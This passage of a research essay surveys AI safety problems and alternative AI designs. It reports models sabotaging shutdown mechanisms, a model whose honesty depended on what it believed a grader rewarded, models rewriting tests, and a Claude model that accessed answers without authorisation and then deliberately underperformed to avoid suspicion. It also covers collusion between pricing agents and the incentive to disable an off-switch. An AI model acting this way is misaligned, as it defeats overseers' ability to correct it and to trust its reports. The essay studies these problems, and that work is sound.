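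Language models face a milder version of shifting goals during training, when developers alternate between objectives. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that this can produce strategies that suit many objectives, strategies that depend on which environment the model recognises, or strategies that are constantly replaced. But this happens before release, when developers can still test the result.

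### Planners that exploit their own errors

A planner with a world model picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it is especially likely to pick plans whose predictions are too optimistic. The overestimate grows as the planner searches more plans. If all available plans are equally good and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking of ten plans will seem about 1.5 points better than it really is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 points better.

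David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained a network to predict a simple version of the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs, and then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent discovered ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing. It survived about 2,090 time steps on average in the imagined game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the predictions more random, the agent could no longer rely on flaws in them, and it survived about 920 steps in the imagined game and 1,090 in the real one.

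Such errors hurt performance, which gives researchers a reason to fix them, but a planner controlling a power station could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed one. Today's coding agents mostly avoid the problem because they rarely search through predictions. However, DeepSeek found that language models can exploit a learned reward model in a similar way.

### Agency and accepting correction

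Agent foundations is the attempt to define in general terms what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a goal, and how it should reason about a world that includes itself. Unlike a chess program, which can treat the board as separate from itself, a robot that can reach its own power cable has to reason about itself as part of the world. Standard decision theory gives little guidance for agents in that position.

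One of the subject's main problems is corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off, and it estimates a 20% chance of being switched off. Disabling the switch would raise its expected score from 8 to 10, so it will disable the switch unless doing so loses it more than 2 points. The agent has this incentive even if it does not fear death, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off.

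Giving the agent the same 10 points if someone switches it off would remove its reason to resist. But in *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues showed that the agent would still have no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new agent it built. They examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

Theorists disagree about how fundamental the difficulty is. According to Byrnes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, considers corrigibility unnatural for a very capable AI because it would care only about how the world ends up. Byrnes thinks an AI could also care about what it does along the way, as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does. Such a person uses their intelligence to be a better friend rather than to look for loopholes in friendship.

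Language models made this debate seem remote because they usually stop when asked. They are trained on text about helpful assistants, and developers train them further to behave like one. OpenAI has used RL on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, and the resulting models did better than comparable ones on a majority of more than 50 tests. But *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when explicitly told not to. Training can evidently make models more willing to accept correction, but nobody has a theory that predicts when it will fail.

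### Many agents at once

Agents that are harmless individually can do harm together. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week when both charge the normal price and 15 when both charge a higher one. If only one returns to the normal price, it earns 20 that week. But if the other responds by lowering its price too, each earns 10 a week from then on. Over three weeks, undercutting then earns 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, while keeping the price high earns 45.

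*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) found that simple RL programs learn to collude on prices without communicating. They kept prices above the competitive level and punished undercutting with a temporary price war. Testing one of the programs by itself would not have revealed the collusion.

Such interactions seemed less urgent with chatbots because each chatbot mostly dealt with a single person. That is no longer a good reason to ignore these interactions now that companies run agents in teams and their agents deal with other companies' agents. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) repeated the pricing experiment with language models and found that they also quickly arrived at high prices.

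### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes expects several of these problems to return together in a much more dangerous form. His argument in *Foom & Doom 2* has five premises:

1. Language models get most of their competence from imitating people.
2. Human norms come along with that competence, so a model that seems nice usually is.
3. A brain-like design will overtake language models, and it will get its competence from RL.
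4. Such an AI will care about people only if its reward function makes it care.
5. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that does this.

Byrnes concludes that, unless someone solves the last problem, the successor to language models will be completely indifferent to people as it pursues its goals, though it may act kindly for as long as that is useful.

Byrnes calls an AI "brain-like" if it would use the same learning methods that allow people to invent technologies and carry out large projects. He does not mean a simulated brain, and the AI need not have human desires. In his design, a world model learns to predict events. The AI thinks of possible plans, and a part called the critic estimates how much reward each would bring. The reward function, which plays the role of hunger and pain in people, then scores what happens and corrects the critic. The whole system keeps learning as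 it works. Nobody has built it yet, but he considers it closer to MuZero than to a language model.

Byrnes supports the first premise with made-up probabilities of producing a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random parameters might succeed with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with 0.1%, and a model after all its RL with 30%. In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and RL by only 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, a little less than the 99% Byrnes claims. But for a mathematician, RL turns a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. Byrnes accepts that imitation could become less important as labs expand RL, and they have expanded it a great deal since he wrote.

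The second premise is that people who are kind in ordinary text usually stay kind when the situation changes, so a model that imitates them will too. This is a tendency at best. Models also learn from fiction, and Byrnes mentions the death threats that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made. He also sees a risk in later training, because RL from human feedback gives the same score to a kind model and to one that acts kind only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. He thinks RL on tasks with checkable answers favours the second kind, because it rewards success by any means.

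Ryan Greenblatt objects to the third premise. He argues that developers can mix imitation with RL in almost any design, and would do so with a brain-like one because it would give better results sooner. Byrnes replies that people do not learn this way. If Alice hears Bob say something, she may decide that he is wrong, and a module that made her repeat it automatically would make her learn less. Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat. Training on other people's code, for example, makes them better at many tasks.

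Greenblatt raised this point to argue that a new design would arrive gradually, and it doesn't show that the design would be safe. But if he is right, early versions would probably pick up some human norms along with human skills. Commercial pressure makes this likely, because a lab with a huge collection of text has little reason not to use it. This would be reassuring only until RL wore those norms away, or until a rival showed that it could do better without the text.

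For the fourth premise, Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a man queue for ice cream. They learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but they will join him only if they want some. Byrnes thinks an RL agent would learn about people in the same way, understanding their feelings perfectly well without sharing them. People are different because they have innate social drives, such as the wish to fit in.

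One objection is that agents often learn habits instead of pursuing reward directly. The coin agent kept running to the right when doing so no longer earned reward, and an agent that had always earned its reward by cooperating might likewise keep cooperating. Byrnes would answer that an agent that never stops learning will eventually find that cheating earns reward. That is probably true of small deceptions, which the agent could discover by accident. It is less clear for large betrayals, because an agent that had come to value cooperation might avoid trying them, like the person who refuses the drug.

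Byrnes defends the fifth premise against the objection that developers could train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use it as the reward. He argues that RL strong enough to build an agent's whole competence would also be strong enough to find the classifier's mistakes, and that a reward based only on observed behaviour teaches the agent not to get caught rather than not to do harm. He wants a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. He considers the problem unsolved but not hopeless, because he believes the human genome achieves something similar with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are.

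His argument is most convincing as a conditional. If a powerful AI learned only from rewards, we would have no good reason to expect it to be as considerate as today's chatbots. It is much more doubtful that anyone will build such an AI. But the reasoning also applies in part to language models, which learn more and more from rewards.

### Reward-seeking in language models

In training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and working out what the grader rewards helps the model score well on nearly every task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model will act like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the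 developers intended.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two aims against each other. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. The documents for one copy describe a grader that prefers a certain coding style, *f*, and company leaders who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If *R* is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

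gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(leaders prefer f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Simply stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised this as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At each stage they made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering three matters of style and every pairing of grader, users, company leaders and EU law, and gave them 14 coding tests. Averaged over the tests, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and changed comparatively little otherwise. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

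They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula above to these rates. The documents made the late model much more honest when it believed that honesty would score well. They did not make it more dishonest, since it already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward.

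The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a loophole. Like the boat, both models had learned to exploit the flaw in their task, in this case by rewriting the tests they were supposed to pass. In one of them, an open OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader shifted the choice of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. In the other, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

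The o3 result comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after RL on checkable answers. It may have had too little RL for the habit to form. Or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its work, a risk that Højmark and colleagues acknowledge for any negative result.

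However, other leading models also show signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, monitoring of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned.

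Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since proposed a general account of why such traits spread in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who also come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several RL set-ups and models.

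Variety in the training tasks may be one source of such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. To see why it might, suppose a model makes 100,000 training attempts, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 1,000 attempts, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking that is rarer at the start needs more varied training to take over.

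If the hypothesis is right, it creates a problem for developers, because varied training is also the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin around during training would have taught the agent to look for it, but varying a language model's training might teach the model to look for the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that this outcome is far from certain. Developers can, for instance, tell a model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to defy them.

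### Which problems are really neglected

Reward loopholes and goal misgeneralisation are no longer neglected. Researchers at several labs and safety organisations study them in language models, usually under the names reward hacking and reward-seeking. Apollo Research made this kind of work its first priority in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), ahead of testing current models for scheming, because such tests cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo's questions about how training shapes goals would apply to almost any system that learns by RL.

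Interactions among agents and errors in world models get more attention outside AI safety than within it. RL researchers study world-model errors because these errors make their agents perform badly, and economists study collusion between agents because it costs consumers money. Safety researchers can borrow from both groups, but neither has much reason to study rare disasters.

The theory of corrigibility, or how to make an AI accept correction, is more plausibly neglected. Developers train models to be corrigible, but only a handful of people still work full-time on agent foundations, the field that studies this theory. Byrnes's search for a reward function that would make a brain-like AI care about people is even more neglected, and nobody has a brain-like AI to test an answer on.

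Researchers have also done little work on goals that change over months of learning, but the lack of a suitable system is a weaker excuse here. They could let a language-model agent update its own parameters as it works and give it the same safety tests every week. This would show whether an agent that passes at first still passes months later, although it would not reproduce Byrnes's design.

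## Alternative AI designs and their claims to safety

Developers could avoid some of these problems by building a different kind of AI. Three proposals aim mainly at safety: Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, guaranteed-safe AI, and Eric Drexler's plan to use many limited services instead of one agent. The companies working on world models, neurosymbolic AI and learning from experience mainly want more capable systems, although Yann LeCun claims that his world-model design would also be safer.

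### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, which would make predictions but have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) traces the danger of today's models to goals that nobody specified. A language model learns to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes deceive each other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the model for how its answers affect the people judging them. Scientist AI would answer questions with probabilities, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers.

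The design starts with the data. Software would rewrite most texts as records of who said what. "This supplement cures colds" would become "a website claimed that this supplement cures colds", which is true whether or not the supplement works. Whether it works is a separate statement, and a neural network called the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Suppose 5% of such supplements work. Websites make the claim for 95% of those that work and for 60% of those that don't, because they earn money from sales. Given the claim, the probability that the supplement works is

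0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.08

A model that imitated the websites would repeat their claim, whereas the Predictor would only raise the probability it gives the claim from 5% to 8%. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the rewriting software but do not yet have a complete method for meeting them.

The Predictor should also consider several explanations at once. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that a system which ignores competing theories will be overconfident and therefore more likely to do harm. For example, a theory with a 70% probability may imply that a new chemical is harmless, while one with a 30% probability implies that it is poisonous. A system that used only the more probable theory would classify the chemical as harmless, whereas averaging over both would give a 30% chance that it is poisonous.

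A second component, the Explainer, generates statements relevant to a question. If the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, it might generate "there will be a storm". If the Predictor gives the storm a 30% chance, and the bridge an 80% chance of closing in a storm and 10% otherwise, its overall probability that the bridge will close should be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. Training would penalise the Predictor for giving 50% when asked directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a test of whether leading language models already have this kind of consistency without such training. Earlier researchers had found that language models violate simpler rules, such as the rule that two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

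The Predictor could then act as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability of a specified harm if an agent takes an action and if it doesn't, and block the action when

logit P(harm if it acts) − logit P(harm if it doesn't) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If the chance of harm is 1% with the action and 0.1% without it, the difference is about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action.

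The rule against rewarding consequences matters because a forecast can cause what it predicts. If a widely trusted AI predicts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. A system that earned reward whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. LawZero's Predictor would learn from a fixed set of data. Developers could add the outcomes of its published forecasts to the data for a later version, but they could not use those outcomes to choose between versions.

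### How strong the argument for Scientist AI is

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share that dangerous Predictors make up, before training, among Predictors that do equally well on the training objective. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share by accident. To use invented numbers, if *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but have not measured either.

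They expect *R* to be small because a harmful plan takes many steps, and the Predictor would have to consistently underestimate the danger of many of them. If a guardrail checked 20 steps and had an independent 10% chance of missing the danger in each, the whole plan would get through once in 10²⁰ attempts. But the errors may not be independent. A single mistake, such as rating a certain chemical as harmless, could make the guardrail miss the danger in all 20 steps. The theorem does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

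A more basic worry is that developers cannot see what a neural network has concluded internally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that rewarding true answers in training may still produce an agent that is dishonest in new situations. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasons in sentences, and that the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences determine the answer. A made-up excuse would therefore tend to make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge it cannot express in words.

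The plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail also has a practical difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) asks why anyone would still use the untrusted AI if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent. One answer is that companies already have agents and customers for them, so they may add a guardrail more readily than replace the agents. LawZero seems to be counting on this. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and that a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude may come later.

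### Guaranteed-safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others proposed that an AI in charge of something important should come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Their approach, guaranteed-safe AI, needs a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that model. The AI can be of any kind, even a language model, as long as it passes the check.

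Suppose an AI controls the drain of a tank that holds 100 litres. In the world model, at most 5 litres flow in each minute, and the open drain removes 8 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The AI checks the level once a minute, opens the drain if it finds 90 litres or more, and closes it when the level is below 90. A verifier can prove that the level will never exceed 95 litres, because it can rise by at most 5 between a reading just under 90 and the next check.

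The proof guarantees safety only if the world model is accurate. If a storm sends in 12 litres in a minute, the tank can go from just under 90 litres to almost 102 and overflow, even though the proof is correct. Supporters reply that the model can include uncertainty, so that the proof guarantees a small probability of failure rather than none, and that a monitor can hand control to a simple backup when the measurements no longer fit the model. This is a good reply for tanks, chips and perhaps power grids, but it is much less convincing for an agent that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice, because nobody has a mathematical model of people that would support a guarantee.

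Proofs now take less effort to produce. Proving that software is correct used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a program follows exact rules, so the researchers did not have to discover how its world works. Claude's success makes verification much easier but does little to solve the problem of modelling the physical and social world.

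The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs the best-known programme for guaranteed-safe AI, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA originally planned to fund tools for writing world models and checking proofs, machine learning that would use those tools, and applications. It had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to do the machine learning, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists that part as cancelled. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that better tools would achieve more than specialised AI systems built to use them.

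ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* adds that the £18 million went to the tools instead, and that timely international agreement on a process for checking AI systems before they act had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme is now shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in both fields already work with exact models. The programme therefore now competes less with language models and is more a way to check their output.

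### Services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that he expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than as one agent with its own goals. To develop a drug, for instance, one service could suggest molecules, another could predict their side effects and a third could draft a clinical trial. Each would stop when its task was done, and people would decide what to do next. Together the services could be as capable as a single superintelligent agent.

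The safety claim is that no service would have a long-term goal, so none would gain anything by resisting shutdown or acquiring power. Developers could also train several services in different ways and have them check each other's work. Drexler thinks safety researchers assume too readily that a capable AI will resemble an animal. Evolution shaped animals as individuals that had to survive to reproduce, but software need not develop under that pressure.

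Critics point to the commercial pressure to turn tools into agents. They also argue that a group of services could behave like an agent even if none of its members is one. For example, if one service keeps choosing the next task for all the others to raise a company's profits, the whole system has a long-term goal. Drexler replies that people can ask for a plan, compare it with others and approve it without giving any system control over the whole project. He accepts that someone may build dangerous agents anyway, and expects advanced services to help defend against them.

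Today's teams of subagents follow half of Drexler's plan. The Kimi K3 demonstration described earlier divided its work among more than 20 subagents with limited tasks, but a lead agent coordinated them, and Drexler wanted people to keep that role. If the subagents are all copies of one model, they are also poor checks on each other because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Planning under built-in constraints

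LeCun calls his alternative the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. The summary leaves out details such as how every leaf on a windblown tree will move, which a model that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to guess. LeCun argues that predicting summaries is closer to how children learn. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

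To plan, the system imagines a sequence of actions and predicts the result of each:

s_t = P(s_{t−1}, a_t)

total cost = D(s_T, g) + C(s_1) + … + C(s_T)

Here *s* is a predicted state, *a* is an action, and *P* is the trained predictor. *D* measures how far the last state is from the goal *g*, and *C* adds a penalty whenever a predicted state violates a constraint. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total, carries out the first one or two, then plans again.

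LeCun has argued since at least 2022 that developers should build safety constraints into an AI system so that training cannot change them. Safety training makes a language model less likely to produce a harmful answer, but a user may still find a prompt that elicits one. The kind of planner LeCun proposes would have the advantage of checking every action against its constraints, which users could not override with a prompt.

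But the constraints apply to predicted outcomes, not actual ones. Suppose a robot is carrying hot soup past a child and can take a short route of 4 seconds or a long one of 9. The planner scores each route by adding its time in seconds to 100 times the predicted probability of a collision, then picks the route with the lower score. If it correctly predicts a 10% risk on the short route and none on the long one, the scores are 14 and 9, so the robot takes the long route. If it wrongly predicts a 1% risk on the short route, that route's score falls to 5, and the robot takes it without breaking any rule it can detect. A search through many plans is especially likely to find such errors, as the agent trained inside an imagined Doom game did.

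JEPA may add another problem because it discards details to save computation. If the position of a child's fingers rarely helps predict what happens next, JEPA's summary of the scene may omit it, and then no constraint on the summary can protect the fingers. Developers could train the system to keep the details that the constraints depend on, and could start with limits that are easy to measure, such as a robot's speed near people. LeCun's claim is most plausible for such robots. An office agent would need constraints against deceiving or exploiting people, which are as hard to write as a good reward function.

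The predictions are not yet reliable either. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* (2026) describes a more favourable study from October. In it, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model with suitable training data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. That would be an impressive gain in efficiency, but a system that represents the world well can still have incomplete constraints.

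LeCun uses "world model" to mean a model that lets an agent predict the results of its own actions, but other companies use the term differently. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li of World Labs describing models that learn how light falls on surfaces and how objects respond to force. LeCun's argument about constraints does not apply to a model that only generates scenes, because such a model does not plan. According to Transformer, World Labs has written that the scenes from its Real-Time Frame Model and Google's Genie 3 are limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is".

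### Learning from experience, and the luck of human text

At Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver wants to extend AlphaZero's method beyond games. The method is attractive because agents that learn without human data could discover things no person has written down. The same way of learning might work for both chess and protein folding, even though a chess program's strategies would be useless for folding proteins.

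In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Rich Sutton claimed that agents that keep learning have some safety benefits. Such an agent can notice when its behaviour upsets people and change it, and developers can gradually correct a bad reward. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow progress. But Silver and Sutton acknowledged that agents acting alone for long periods could be riskier, and that an AI that did not think in human terms could be harder to understand. Gradual correction also works only if people notice the mistakes and survive them.

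Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research nonprofit Convergent Research, thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised language models instead of agents like these. He told Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing seem to pick up an approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust to make the models honest and helpful. An agent that learned only from rewards would lack this starting point. Marblestone also thinks a design based on neuroscience might be "pretty dangerous".

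If he is right, the labs got this safety benefit by luck, since they chose human text because it was plentiful and it worked. They could also lose it by accident, because they now add more and more RL for commercial reasons, and the experiments on o3 suggest that this can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward.

Bengio fears that language models learn self-preservation and deception from human text, and thinks a predictor without goals would be safer. Marblestone thinks a language model is safer than an agent trained from scratch. These views are compatible because they compare language models with different alternatives. LeCun's design has a related problem, because a planner that learned mostly from video would pick up few human norms and its safety would depend almost entirely on its constraints.

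### Neurosymbolic systems

In the 1970s, researchers built a program for diagnosing bacterial infections by asking doctors how they did it and writing down hundreds of if-then rules. Anyone could read the rules and see why the program had reached a diagnosis. But the program lacked any knowledge that the doctors could not put into words.

Neurosymbolic start-ups hope to keep the readable structure and let a neural network supply the rest. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a very dense net that will always have some holes. He wants to connect the model to a graph of concepts that the system can revise as it works, so that it can come up with ideas that weren't in its training. The company sells this as a way to generate scientific hypotheses.

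Any safety benefit would come from letting people inspect the graph and programs check its steps. But a neural network still determines what goes into the graph. It could write "the patient consented" when the patient had not, and every later step would be logically correct. Supporters can answer that a false statement in a graph is easier to find than a false assumption spread across billions of parameters. Someone would still have to look for it, though, and nobody could read a graph with millions of entries in full.

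It is also unclear how much the symbols add. Unreasonable Labs reports that its system, when asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, suggested a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. When a Transformer reporter and an editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

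### What "neglected" means for each design

LawZero has grown quickly. It started with 15 employees and $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), and Patriquin counted about 40 employees in July 2026, with plans for 100 within a year. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Part of the money will pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had also donated computing resources.

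Nvidia has also invested in LeCun's AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The table lists these sums with the others. The ARIA figure comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and the figures for the last three companies come from Transformer.

| Design | Organisation | Money | What is still missing |
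|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | up to C$300 million | A test of the complete system |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | ARIA | £59 million | World models for messy settings |
| Services | no large one | no large fund | A test of the safety claim |
| JEPA with planning | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Reliable predictions and adequate constraints |
| Generated worlds | World Labs | $1 billion | Physics accurate enough to plan with |
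| Learning from experience | Ineffable Intelligence | over $1 billion | A reward that makes agents care about people |
| Neurosymbolic AI | Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Evidence that the symbols add much |

Scientist AI is now adequately funded by the standards of safety research, but it is untested. Its main support is a theorem whose key quantities nobody has measured. LawZero could start with small Predictors, hide a false belief or a goal in some of them, and measure how often the guardrail fails.

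The safety of Drexler's plan is also untested. Companies already build teams of limited agents, but nobody seems to be checking whether dividing the work this way makes it safer. Researchers could give the same long tasks to one agent and to a set of separate services under human direction, and count how often each breaks a rule or resists being stopped. Of the experiments needed to test these designs, this one would probably cost the least, because it needs only existing language models.

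Purely symbolic AI was tried for a long time and did badly, so neglect alone doesn't explain its decline. The hybrids are newer and have received little funding. Reinforcement learning from scratch has also been tried seriously, with superhuman results in games and well-known failures when the reward was wrong.

AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have plenty of money, but investors provided it to build more capable AI. Outsiders can't easily judge what the two companies will do about safety. AMI was still in a "research and building phase" in September and would not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. World Labs is further along. It has released a system called Atlas to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

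### Why more variety may not mean more safety

Researching many AI designs improves the field's chance of finding one that works. This is not a reason to deploy them all, because a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose three very different designs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If companies deploy all three, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

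A safer design reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it replaces a riskier one or protects people from it. If a design with a 2% risk replaced one with a 10% risk, the total risk would fall to 2%. If companies used both, it would rise to about 12%. If companies kept the riskier design but added a guardrail that prevented half of its catastrophes and caused no new ones, the risk would fall to 5%.

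Companies will mostly choose among these designs based on capability. If Silver's agents turned out to be better engineers than language models, other labs would copy them whether or not Marblestone was right about human text. Spending a billion dollars on a capable alternative can therefore make AI more dangerous even as it makes research more varied. Companies need some other reason to adopt safety-first designs, such as a legal requirement or lower insurance premiums. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, which may already give companies such a reason.

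## Whether safety work on language models carries over

If a company replaced its language models with one of these designs, safety researchers would have to check the new system with methods developed mostly on language models. Those methods could transfer in two ways. In direct transfer, researchers apply a method to the new system itself, for example by giving it the same test for deception. In indirect transfer, trusted language models help people build, test or supervise the new system.

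A safety method that works only on language models can still help make other kinds of planners safer. For example, researchers could not read the chain of thought of a planner that does not use words, but reading a language model's chain of thought might show that the model is honest enough to check the planner's code.

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests transfer most easily because they measure only what a system does. Researchers could give the shutdown test used by Schlatter and colleagues to any agent that can use a computer, and reuse most of the test software. A robot that cannot read would need a different version, but researchers could still give it a task, try to interrupt it and see whether it interferes.

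The same test results may not mean the same thing for a new kind of system, though. Testers try a few hundred situations to predict behaviour in millions of others. This works for language models partly because they imitate people, whose honesty is fairly consistent. An agent that learned only from rewards might tell the truth in every test but lie in situations where lying had been rewarded. Researchers would have to check the old tests against the new system's behaviour in use, which takes time.

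### Interpretability

Interpretability methods have worked well on new architectures, even though they rely on a network's internals, which change with its design. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, which replace full attention with a running summary. One method steers what the model writes by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Another reads off what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The third tries to recover the right answer from a model trained to give wrong ones under certain conditions. Most of these techniques worked, and the running summary made it possible to improve some of them.

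*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare a transformer with a Mamba model. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Most components in one model had a similar counterpart in the other.

The models in both studies differed in architecture, but all had learned to predict text. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues trained simple classifiers called probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, and found many. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined an RL agent that searched mazes for cheese. They found eleven channels in its network that tracked the cheese, and could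 partly control where the agent went by editing them.

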